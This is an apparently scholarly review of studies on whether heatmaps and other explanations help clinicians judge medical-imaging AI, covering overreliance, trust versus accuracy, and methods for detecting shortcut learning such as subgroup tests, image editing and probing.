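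Giving radiologists more information doesn't seem to be enough either. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists right and wrong suggestions about mammograms, with no, partial or extensive explanation. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, however much explanation they had. In a second experiment, encouraging a positive or negative attitude to AI beforehand also made little difference. This was a pilot study, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but an effect as large as the halving in Milan should have been easier to see.

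### Reading the image before seeing the advice

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an article for radiology trainers, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before looking at the AI's output. He calls this the easiest protection available. A reader who has already formed an opinion can at least see that the AI disagrees, while one who sees the AI's advice first may never form an independent opinion.

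The results from his own study are less encouraging. Without heatmaps, radiologists who had read the mammogram first dropped a correct answer in 61 of 180 cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 65 of 180 for advice shown first, because a radiologist can only drop a correct answer after giving one. If their first answers were right about as often as when they read alone (86.2%), about 155 of the 180 were correct, and they dropped 39% of those.

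Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's output either before or after giving their first answer. Those who saw it before their first answer then answered again with the output hidden, so everyone gave two answers per image. The final answers were about equally accurate in both groups. They differed by 0.5 percentage points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians, and both differences could easily be due to chance. But these averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so a benefit in one could hide harm in the other.

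Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were right on at least some images where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. Showing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the effect wasn't statistically significant for any display. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 percentage points, with written explanations. The paper's abstract states that showing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. These results point in that direction but are too weak to establish it.

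The measure also doesn't reliably identify who deferred to the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of being wrong on both images that the AI got wrong, and would then be counted as deferential. It is also unsurprising that deferential participants did worse without AI, because people who are bad at the task are more likely to get those images wrong whether or not they trust the AI.

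Reading the images first may still be worthwhile if radiologists write down their own answer before opening the AI's, because the department can later check how often they changed it and whether the change was right. Pesapane similarly recommends recording each disagreement with the AI, so that after a year a department can see where the tool fails on its own patients.

### Why the results conflict

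The studies probably differ most in where the wrong advice came from. In the Milan study, Pesapane and colleagues altered the model's advice to make it wrong, and the heatmaps may still have reflected its original answers. In the skin study, the heatmap and the error came from the same model. Prinster and colleagues chose boxes to accompany simulated advice. The large benefit appears only where the heatmap could have contradicted the advice. If Pesapane and colleagues had also changed the heatmaps to match the wrong advice, the benefit might have been much smaller.

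A heatmap can also be more informative for some images than others. A mammogram covers the whole breast, and a small suspicious area is easy to overlook. A heatmap gives the radiologist a specific place to look again, which may lead to the right answer even if the heatmap reveals nothing about the model's error. Highlighting the mole in a close-up photograph adds very little, because everyone already knows where to look.

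A second look helps only if the reader can judge what is there. Breast radiologists can decide whether a highlighted mass looks benign. Most lay people can't do this for a mole, even after a short tutorial, so highlighting its border may only make the prediction look better supported. This would explain why heatmaps helped in Milan but not among the lay people. More expertise doesn't always bring a larger benefit, though, because the least experienced radiologists in Milan improved the most. They had more room to improve, and even they were trained to read mammograms.

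The type of explanation also matters. Heatmaps were less persuasive than text in the skin study, and they reduced the overreliance that text caused in Kayser and colleagues' study. This may be because text can give a reason for a wrong answer, while a heatmap leaves the reader to find one. Neither result shows that heatmaps reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, and only the Milan study clearly suggests that they do.

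Whether readers saw the advice before or after their own reading explains less, since the benefit for the radiologists in Milan was almost the same either way. Because of the order of the sessions, practice could account for some of the benefit in Milan, but it couldn't have affected the comparison of displays in the skin study, where each person saw only one display.

In his article for trainers, Pesapane writes that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make an incorrect assessment more convincing. He recommends treating it as a prompt to look again, never as reassurance. His advice fits the Milan result if the radiologists there used heatmaps that way.

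### Rejecting a wrong answer without finding the shortcut

Heatmaps may have halved overreliance in Milan, but they didn't help any radiologist there detect a shortcut, because the study didn't include one. The researchers changed the model's recommendations after it produced them. A radiologist who rejected one of these recommendations because the model seemed to be using the wrong part of the image would have made the right decision but been mistaken about the cause of the error.

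A clinician can reject wrong advice without learning anything about the model. Suppose a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax and misses one in a patient who has no drain. A radiologist who sees the edge of the collapsed lung will overrule the model, whatever the heatmap shows. This protects the patient, but the radiologist may attribute the miss to a faint lung edge or a poor image. The model will then keep missing pneumothoraces in patients without drains, including when less careful colleagues use it.

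When a model uses chest drains as a shortcut, the heatmap that could reveal this often accompanies a correct answer. This is one of the mismatches Kayser and colleagues describe, in which the advice is correct but the explanation is bad. If a reader study scores only the diagnosis, noticing that the heatmap highlights the drain doesn't raise the radiologist's score, and rejecting the correct answer out of suspicion counts as an error.

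| | Heatmap highlights the drain | Heatmap highlights the lung |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Accept the diagnosis, but suspect the model | Accept the diagnosis |
| **Model is wrong** | Reject the diagnosis and suspect the model | Reject the diagnosis; the heatmap gives no reason to suspect a shortcut |

The table gives the best response in each situation. Studies of overreliance measure whether people reject the diagnosis in the bottom row, where it is wrong. To find the shortcut, someone has to become suspicious of the model in the left-hand column, even when the diagnosis is right. The three radiologists in Wollek and colleagues' study seem to have become suspicious, although this hardly changed their answers.

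Overreliance also depends on how much readers trust AI in general. Someone who distrusts all AI will reject much of its advice, right or wrong, without being able to tell a sound model from one that relies on drains. In Milan, the radiologists' accuracy on the unchanged cases suggests that they didn't reject advice this indiscriminately. But all their advice came from a single model, so the study couldn't test whether heatmaps would have helped them tell a sound model from a faulty one.

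## Trust and confidence compared with diagnostic accuracy

Only a few studies deliberately give clinicians wrong advice. Many more show them a model's ordinary output with an explanation, then record what they think of it, how well they diagnose, or both. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for imaging models, with 861 participants. Thirty-seven of the studies tested heatmaps or related methods. The table covers explanations of all kinds and counts only studies that measured the outcome directly.

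| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis or decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust improved in 73% of the studies that measured it and diagnosis in 68%. These figures are too close to support the conclusion by Ud Din and colleagues that heatmaps win clinicians' approval more reliably than they improve diagnoses. That conclusion may still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from the better individual studies.

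The review rates only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 31 as high. These add up to 52, but the review includes 51 studies, so one of the counts must be wrong. Thirty-three of the studies had ten participants or fewer, and the review automatically rates any study with fewer than ten as high risk. The largest study recruited 118 people without medical expertise, so the number of clinicians is closer to 740 than to the total of 861 participants.

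Ud Din and colleagues warn that many of the positive results may come from studies too small to support them. A small study usually reaches statistical significance only if chance has made the effect look bigger than it is. If researchers are also more likely to publish positive results, a count of published studies will be too favourable.

Safety here means whether explanations reduce overreliance. Both studies with good results used displays designed to make clinicians deliberate. One showed similar earlier cases, and the other gave arguments for and against a diagnosis. In one of the two studies with bad results, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, which is worrying but doesn't show that the explanations caused it. The study that found no change tested coloured saliency maps with 16 orthopaedists. These results don't support ordinary heatmaps, but there are too few of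 them to show that heatmaps do harm.

### What a heatmap adds to the prediction

The review counts a diagnosis as improved if clinicians did better than they had either without the explanation or without any AI. A clinician who sees a prediction and a heatmap may do better than one working alone just because the prediction is good. To find out what the heatmap contributes, a study has to compare the prediction alone with the prediction plus the heatmap.

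*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, compared trust and confidence with diagnostic accuracy among 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training. Each looked at up to 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and judged whether the tumour was a lower grade or a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best on their tests of faithfulness.

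The first row of the table gives the published averages. The other two rows split the 759 sets of answers by whether the AI was right, using the paper's counts.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right (of 670) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (of 89) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

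Accuracy rose by 6.0 percentage points between the first column (no AI) and the last (AI with heatmaps), but 5.2 of those points came before anyone had seen a heatmap. The remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Ud Din and colleagues cite the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect on diagnosis, although they point out elsewhere that the heatmap added nothing significant. If other studies in that row of their table also compared AI plus explanation with no AI, the 68% overstates the effect of explanations.

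The bottom row matters most for catching errors. When the AI was wrong, the neurosurgeons gave eight fewer correct answers after seeing its prediction, then one more after seeing the heatmap. Across all the scans, they changed only 13 answers after seeing a heatmap, nine for the better and four for the worse. With heatmaps, they were about as accurate as the AI on its own, which was right on 88% of these scans.

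Showing the heatmap after the neurosurgeons had already answered twice may have hidden some of its benefit. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people are reluctant to revise an answer they have committed to. But the neurosurgeons changed 44 answers after seeing the prediction, so they were willing to revise when they thought they had a reason.

Interviews suggest why the heatmaps explained so little to clinicians. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a coloured patch marked dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, but then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue had no colour, and couldn't tell from the heatmap what the patch meant.

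Jin and colleagues also asked the neurosurgeons to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The average was 5.3 at the start, rose to 6.7 after they saw a page of the AI's test results, and stayed about the same, at 6.6, after they had worked through the scans with predictions and heatmaps. Opinions spread out in that last stage, with the median rising from 7 to 8 and the lowest rating falling from 3 to 0.

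### A heatmap without a prediction

Some studies don't test how clinicians perform when they see the model's prediction without a heatmap. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images twice, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But a heatmap that highlights a tumour also reveals that the model has found something there, so simply giving the radiologists the model's answer might have helped just as much. Seeing the same images a second time may also have improved their accuracy.

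In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists classified 200 BI-RADS 4 (suspicious) breast lesions as benign or malignant. Biopsies had shown that 99 were cancer. The radiologists saw an occlusion heatmap first, then the model's prediction and certainty, the opposite order to Jin and colleagues' study.

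The radiologists' accuracy was 75.0% without AI, 75.3% with the heatmap alone, and 77.8% with the heatmap, prediction, and certainty together. The increase from 75.0% to 77.8% was statistically significant (p = 0.045) and is the improvement in the paper's title. Nearly all of it came after the radiologists saw the prediction and certainty. The heatmap may still have helped them use those two, but the study can't show whether it did, because nobody saw the prediction and certainty without it.

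Changes based on the heatmap alone were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for other changes. At those rates, the heatmap should have lowered accuracy slightly, but accuracy reportedly rose by 0.3 points, so the published figures are not quite consistent. Either way, the effect on accuracy was tiny.

Three of the four radiologists nevertheless called the heatmap a useful check on the algorithm's quality, and the more experienced ones in particular said it increased their confidence in the model. All four said the prediction's certainty affected how much they trusted it. They reported revising their own answer when the model was 70% to 80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible. This matches the review's pattern of approval without a measurable gain in accuracy, although four radiologists are too few to establish it.

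Comparisons like this are rare. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies of explanations for mammography models and found none that tested radiologists' performance or workflow. Their search evidently missed some, since Jungmann and colleagues' study did. Still, most developers of these methods don't seem to test them with clinicians.

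### When more explanation lowered accuracy

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, found a case in which accuracy fell but trust did not. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists and oncologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified sets of ten images, first without AI and then with four AI displays in a fixed order. The first display gave only the AI's classification. The second added the probability of each class, the third added the estimated location of the tumour, and the fourth marked that location at two levels of confidence.

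Clinicians' accuracy was about 74% with the first two displays. It fell by 7.3 percentage points, to about 66%, with the third, which added the tumour's location, and stayed near that level with the fourth. Average trust barely changed when the location was added, rising from 3.03 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. Clinicians took longer with the fourth display than with the first and found the AI harder to understand. They still did better with each of the four displays than without AI.

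With ten images per display, 7.3 points is less than one extra mistake per clinician. Tiredness could have contributed, because every clinician saw the location display third. The clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as before, so the AI may also have been wrong more often on the later images.

The location came from a separate part of the system, trained to outline tumours, rather than from a heatmap of the classifier. An outline in the right place therefore didn't show how the classifier had reached its answer, though a clinician could easily have assumed it did. The study is reasonable evidence that adding detail doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence that heatmaps in particular do harm.

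### Two studies that differ from the review's account

Ud Din and colleagues emphasize a trial of AI in working emergency departments. They report that physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) describe something different in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*.

During the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, two emergency departments in southern California added a coloured overlay to chest X-rays, showing the model's estimated probability of pneumonia at each pixel. The overlay therefore showed the model's prediction itself, not a Grad-CAM explanation of it. Forty-five physicians completed 202 short surveys, and in 41 of these (20%) they said that the overlay had contributed to a decision. They mentioned treatment in 12 of the 41, further tests in 11, and the final diagnosis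 in six. Several physicians said that they had ordered COVID-19 tests because of the AI, and that some of the tests had come back positive.

The overlay apparently changed some decisions, but Carlile and colleagues didn't measure accuracy or include a comparison group, so the study can't show whether those decisions improved. It is evidence that clinicians will use such a display on a busy ward, and it can't support a claim that heatmaps have no effect.

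Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the machine*, interviewed 27 clinicians about an AI that checked eye scans for side effects of cancer drugs. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians' understanding varied between six types of output and was often worse than they thought. This casts doubt on the first row of the review's table, since many of the studies in that row measured understanding by asking clinicians to rate how clear an explanation was.

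The participants were ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists, although the review calls them ophthalmologists. Oncologists don't usually interpret eye scans, so the gap between actual and perceived understanding may be smaller among the specialists who do.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

The better results come from explanations that do more than highlight part of an image. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnoses using features dermatologists themselves look for. The study's 116 participants, a figure given in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, than when they used an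 AI without explanations. Chanda and colleagues also measured accuracy, but the gains they highlight are in confidence and trust.

A later experiment did find better diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists assessed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI. Comparing against a standard AI isolates the effect of the explanation, so this is better evidence than an improvement over no AI. The gain is modest and 16 images are few, but the result shows that explanations can improve diagnosis beyond what a prediction alone provides.

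A heatmap may not do the same, because it marks a place without giving a reason. Chanda and colleagues point out that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the AI used it, though the AI may have used a ruler or a surgical mark in the same area. If an explanation names the feature, the dermatologist can at least check whether it appears in the image.

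### When more trust is justified

More trust in a model can be justified. The neurosurgeons initially rated their trust in the model at about 5 out of 10, although it was more accurate than they were. Seeing its test results gave them a good reason to trust it more, and following its predictions made them more accurate. Clinicians should also become more confident in their own diagnoses when good advice makes those diagnoses more likely to be right. The extra confidence is useful only if it goes to correct diagnoses.

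Clinicians' confidence is warranted if it rises when the model is right and falls when it is wrong. An average trust rating can't measure this. Suppose a model is right 88% of the time and clinicians start out 70% confident in each of its answers.

| | When the model is right | When the model is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Heatmap A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Heatmap B | 72% | 40% | 68% |

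The numbers in this example are invented. In a survey of trust, heatmap A would look better and heatmap B would look slightly harmful. But A raises clinicians' confidence in the model's errors as much as in its correct answers, while B gives them a reason to doubt the errors. A has some value because it brings average confidence closer to the model's true accuracy of 88%, but a table of test results could do the same without implying that anyone had checked the individual answer.

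Measuring warranted confidence requires separate ratings for right and wrong answers, with and without the heatmap. Many evaluations can't provide these ratings. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly. If the heatmaps for its mistakes look equally plausible, the high rating is a reason for concern. The clinicians also saw signs in 9% of the heatmaps that the model was using artefacts. A model that relies on a shortcut can still classify images correctly, and an average plausibility score would hide the problem.

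The neurosurgeons rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. Among the four examples Jin and colleagues publish, one heatmap for a correct prediction averaged only 3.1, while one for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7, although the researchers question the reference diagnosis for that second scan. A neurosurgeon who relied on how plausible these two heatmaps looked would have doubted the correct prediction and accepted the incorrect one. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, so the ratings don't show how often such mismatches occur.

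Wysocki and colleagues found the most encouraging evidence that explanations can help clinicians judge when to trust AI. Explanations raised clinicians' trust when the AI's output agreed with expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, they lowered experienced clinicians' trust, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. The ratings came from interviews with small groups about prepared scenarios, using several kinds of explanation, so they don't show that heatmaps would have the same effect in clinical practice.

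Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, but the explanations were named features and typical examples, not heatmaps. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, physicians became slightly more confident with heatmaps, but their diagnoses improved no more than with the prediction alone. Neither result shows that heatmaps generally raise confidence in wrong answers.

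Even if a study measured clinicians' confidence well, that confidence would be warranted only for the kinds of patient in the study. If nearly every test image showing a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain, clinicians' confidence in a model that relied on drains would look justified, but it would be misplaced for patients without a drain.

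## Confirming a shortcut by changing the image or the test set

An auditor who suspects that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains can test this without interpreting a heatmap. The auditor can change the image, for example by removing the drain, or choose test images in which the drain and the disease are not correlated. If the model's score depends on the drain and not the collapsed lung, the auditor has confirmed the shortcut.

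The table compares these tests with a heatmap. The last row covers counterfactual images, which software has edited to change the model's output or to test one feature.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | One image and, for most methods, the model's internals | Diffuse cues, and some small or duplicated objects |
| Subgroup test | A record of the suspected feature for every test image | Features nobody recorded |
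| Removing or adding an object | A named object and a convincing edit | Other cues that carry the same information |
| External test | Labelled images from another hospital | Shortcuts that work at both hospitals |
| Probing | The model's internals and many labelled images | Whether the model uses the information it contains |
| Counterfactual images | An image generator, often with access to the model's internals | Cues that the generator can't draw or people can't see |

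### Splitting the test images by the suspected feature

For a subgroup test, someone first records whether each test image shows a drain. Disease and drain together give four groups of images, and the auditor can compare either diseased group with either disease-free group. A model that detected only drains would get these AUCs:

| Diseased images | Disease-free images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With drain | Without drain | 1.0 |
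| With drain | With drain | 0.5 |
| Without drain | Without drain | 0.5 |
| Without drain | With drain | 0 |

A sound model would score about the same in every row if the disease is equally hard to see with and without a drain. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' tests on drains correspond to the first and third rows. The last row is the most revealing because relying on the drain gives the wrong answer there.

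That row needs X-rays of people who have a drain but no pneumothorax, for example because the lung has already re-expanded. Such images are scarce. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found only 16 in the test data of the CANDID-PTX collection. If a model wrongly flagged 13 of the 16, its true error rate on such images could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 96%.

Unlike a heatmap, a subgroup test measures harm directly by counting the extra missed cases or false alarms in an identifiable group of patients. It also works on a product whose internals are secret, because the auditor needs only the model's scores.

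### Removing the object, or removing the disease

An auditor can also paste a drain into disease-free images, or cover the drain in diseased ones, and count how many of the model's predictions change. This compares each image with its own original, so differences between patients don't matter. But the edit itself may affect the score, so a sensible control is to paste in a harmless line of similar size and brightness and subtract its effect.

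If editing the image doesn't change the model's prediction, the model may still be using the shortcut, because other parts of the image can contain the same information, as in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

Pérez-García and colleagues used image editing to fill the nearly empty group in the subgroup test, X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. They used an image generator to erase the pneumothorax from X-rays that showed both. The generator used experts' outlines to determine which area to change and which to leave alone, so the drain stayed. This produced 628 usable images.

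They tested two models on these images. One was trained on CANDID-PTX, where drains and pneumothorax nearly always appear together. The other was trained on a different collection and was also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain.

| Model | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained to outline pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

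The ordinary test did not distinguish the two models. On the edited images, the first model reported a pneumothorax in about 82% of patients whose pneumothorax had been edited out. The second model is the control, because its accuracy should also have collapsed if the editing had left traces of the disease or made the images look strange. Its accuracy fell less, which could reflect some reliance on drains, some imperfect edits, or both.

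The same experiment with COVID-19 gave an even larger drop. A model trained on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another was right on 99.1% of the real test images but on only 5.5% of images from which the software had erased the signs of COVID-19. A model trained on positive and negative cases from a single source scored 74.4% on the real images and 76.0% on the edited ones, so a buyer who looked only at the real images would have picked the worse model.

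The outlines matter because an image generator can learn the same correlations as the model under test. When Pérez-García and colleagues asked an image editor to remove a pneumothorax without giving it outlines, it also removed the drain. If they had used those images for testing, a model that relied on drains would have correctly reported no pneumothorax and passed. Even with outlines, the researchers can't guarantee that nothing else in the image changes.

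Removing an object from an image can also reveal that a model uses signs of disease as a shortcut for detecting the object. In *PRISM* (2025), software erased medical devices from chest X-rays, but a classifier trained to detect devices still reported them. It had probably learned to infer a device from the fluid around the lung that often accompanies one. Faint traces of the erased device could also explain the result, though a classifier retrained with edited images did recognise that the device was gone.

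### Choosing a hospital where the link is broken

An external test needs no suspicion at all, which is its main advantage over the tests above. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the new hospital happens to work. For a model that detects only drains, the AUC is

0.5 + (p − q) ÷ 2

where p is the share of diseased patients with a drain and q is the share of disease-free patients with one. With the earlier figures of 75% and 25%, this gives 0.75. At a hospital where the shares are 60% and 5%, the AUC would be about 0.78. The external test would then make a useless model look slightly better than it did at home.

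An auditor who already suspects a shortcut can therefore choose a site where its link to the disease should be weak. For drains, that might be an emergency department that takes X-rays before any treatment. If hardly anyone there has a drain, the AUC of a model that detects only drains falls to about 0.5.

When a model performs worse at a new hospital, researchers still need to find out why. The hospital may define the disease differently, see milder cases or use different scanners. A heatmap can suggest what to investigate next, as in the University of Washington's audit of COVID-19 models, and a subgroup test at the new hospital can then measure how much the suspected cause affects performance.

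It also helps to know how the training data were assembled. Müller and Berens found that models' reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly the shortcut was associated with the label in training. A hospital could ask a vendor how often drains appeared in training images with and without pneumothorax, and prioritize the subgroup test if the difference is large.

### Probing MedCLIP layer by layer

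A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the numbers inside a network at one stage of processing. If a probe can predict whether a drain is present, the network has encoded drains. But the OSCAR experiments showed that a network can encode a feature without relying on it.

Pedersen and colleagues instead used probes to predict the disease in their August 2026 study of MedCLIP, the model trained on X-rays and reports. They examined how early in the network the prediction became confident. They drew on experiments with artificial shortcuts by Boland and colleagues, who found that noise across the whole image raised confidence in early layers and a small red square raised it in later ones.

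MedCLIP's image network has 16 building blocks. The researchers kept it fixed and trained 17 probes, one on each block and one on the final output. They did this three times, for pneumothorax in the NIH collection and for pneumothorax and an enlarged heart in PadChest, a Spanish collection. They measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5.

For pneumothorax in the NIH images, confidence stayed low until block 13 and then rose, reaching 0.35 to 0.41 for diseased images but staying below 0.25 for disease-free ones. Disease-free images with a drain ended with higher confidence than those without. Pedersen and colleagues consider this late divergence consistent with a localised shortcut.

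This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that ignores drains might produce much the same curves. Confidence also rose late in diseased images without a drain, and a collapsed lung is itself a localised feature. The higher confidence on disease-free images with drains is ambiguous too, because probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.5 and so count as equally confident. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the drain pushed the prediction towards disease or away from it. Comparing the average predicted probabilities would show which.

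The small difference in AUC between images with and without drains is also weak evidence about whether the model relies on drains. Pedersen and colleagues count diseased and disease-free images within each group, which suggests that the two AUCs correspond to the middle rows of the table above. A model that detected only drains would show no difference, because it would score 0.5 in both rows.

Pedersen and colleagues also compared two makes of scanner in PadChest. For an enlarged heart, the curves showed no sign of a shortcut. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at block 3, as expected for a diffuse cue such as scanner noise. But one of the scanners supplied only four of the diseased test images, and its images also have a letter "R" in the corner. They conclude that they can't tell from the curves whether any shortcut there is diffuse or localised. The data had other faults, including a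 skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

Unlike a heatmap, probing doesn't need the cue to have a location in the image. It can also distinguish between models that perform alike. Müller and Berens found differences in internal features that didn't show up in classification scores. To find out whether such a difference affects patients, an auditor would still have to change the images or the test set.

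### Editing an image until the prediction changes

In the tests so far, a person chooses what to change. In some counterfactual methods, software instead finds edits to the image that alter the prediction of the model under test, and a person then looks at what has changed.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, describe a simple version. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E compresses an X-ray x into a short code z, and the decoder D turns the code back into an X-ray. If f is the classifier's score, the method is:

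z(λ) = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x(λ) = D(z(λ))

Moving the code along the gradient ∂f(D(z))/∂z raises the score. A negative λ moves it the other way and lowers the score. Decoding the code at several values of λ produces a series of X-rays that form a short animation.

Suppose the code had only two numbers, one for the width of the gap around a collapsed lung and one for the brightness of a drain. If the score rises by 0.1 per unit of width and 0.4 per unit of brightness, setting λ to −1 lowers the width by 0.1 and the brightness by 0.4. In the animation, the drain fades much more than the gap closes, so the viewer can see that the classifier depends more on the drain.

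Changing the pixels directly would usually produce a faint speckle that changes the classifier's output but means nothing to a person. The decoder prevents this because it can produce only images that resemble X-rays. For the same reason, the edit can involve the whole image. If a classifier relies on brightness, the X-ray gets darker or lighter, which a heatmap can't show.

The decoder also limits what the animation can show. Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays through the autoencoder without any shift. This alone lowered the classifiers' scores by an average of 0.12 for diseased images and 0.04 for the others. The autoencoder had removed some of the information the classifiers were using, so no animation could show it. An auditor can run the same check on any image editor.

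### Do radiologists judge better with the animations?

Cohen and colleagues tested the animations with two radiologists, who had two and 12 years of experience. The radiologists assessed 240 positive predictions, 40 for each of six findings. Half of the predictions were false. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with the animation and a heatmap made from it. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

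With the animation, confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points (p = 0.01), while confidence in false alarms rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant (p = 0.57). These results don't establish that the animation raised confidence only in correct predictions. The two increases differ by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, calculated from the published spreads by treating the ratings as independent, so the true difference could well be zero. The radiologists also never judged a prediction without any explanation.

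According to *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, the animations worked best for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false alarms. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. In the animation the port shrank, which made the mistake obvious. But there were only 40 ratings of each kind, and masses had the best results of six findings, so these figures may be partly due to chance.

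One radiologist was also sure that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax just because the X-ray showed a chest tube. By then the radiologist had reviewed hundreds of predictions, which is closer to an audit than to reading one patient's X-ray. Cohen and colleagues note that the classifier used images of 224 by 224 pixels, probably too coarse to show the fine edge of a collapsed lung. They didn't check the radiologist's suspicion with a subgroup test, so it remained unconfirmed.

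### RoentMod and the changes nobody asked for

Newer image editors take written requests. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined two existing image generators in *RoentMod*, which lets a user supply a real chest X-ray and request, for example, a mass in the right upper lung. They applied eight such requests to each of 100 X-rays with no reported findings, producing 800 edited images. A radiologist and a radiology resident then checked 400 each without knowing what had been requested.

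The readers found 93% of the images realistic. The requested change was present in 89% to 99% of images for six of the eight findings, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped those two. The 800 images included no real X-rays, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the ratings too favourable.

The check also exposed a serious side effect. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images requested to show oedema, which makes medical sense because a failing heart often causes oedema. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each other request.

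Cooke and colleagues used the edited images to test four existing models that each report many findings. They added one finding to an image and measured how much each model's scores for the other findings changed, in percentiles of that model's usual scores. In all four models, adding a finding changed the scores for unrelated findings. Adding a lung mass raised the Ark+ model's scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting others.

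That conclusion doesn't follow for an enlarged heart, because a model that reports one on these images will often be right. Cooke and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the models' outputs with how often the readers had seen each finding. Changes that readers can't see are a harder problem, and Cooke and colleagues accept that these could distort the test. Two of the models tended to report oedema whatever the editor had added. This could be a shortcut, but the editor may also have left a faint haze or texture that the models classify as oedema.

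The results from edited X-rays have some support from real images. A model trained on both real and edited X-rays reacted much less to unrelated findings than a similar model trained only on real ones. It also had a higher AUC, including for five of the six findings on images from other hospitals. However, the extra training images could have helped for other reasons. The model also tended to miss a finding when another was present, because each edited image had only one added finding.

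*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes RadCF, an image editor designed for tighter control. RadCF uses recorded attributes such as sex, age and beam direction instead of a written request. It first identifies what in the image these attributes don't account for, then changes one attribute and rebuilds the image. This allows edits that can't be confined to an outlined region, such as changing the beam direction, one of the suspected shortcuts in the British COVID-19 benchmark.

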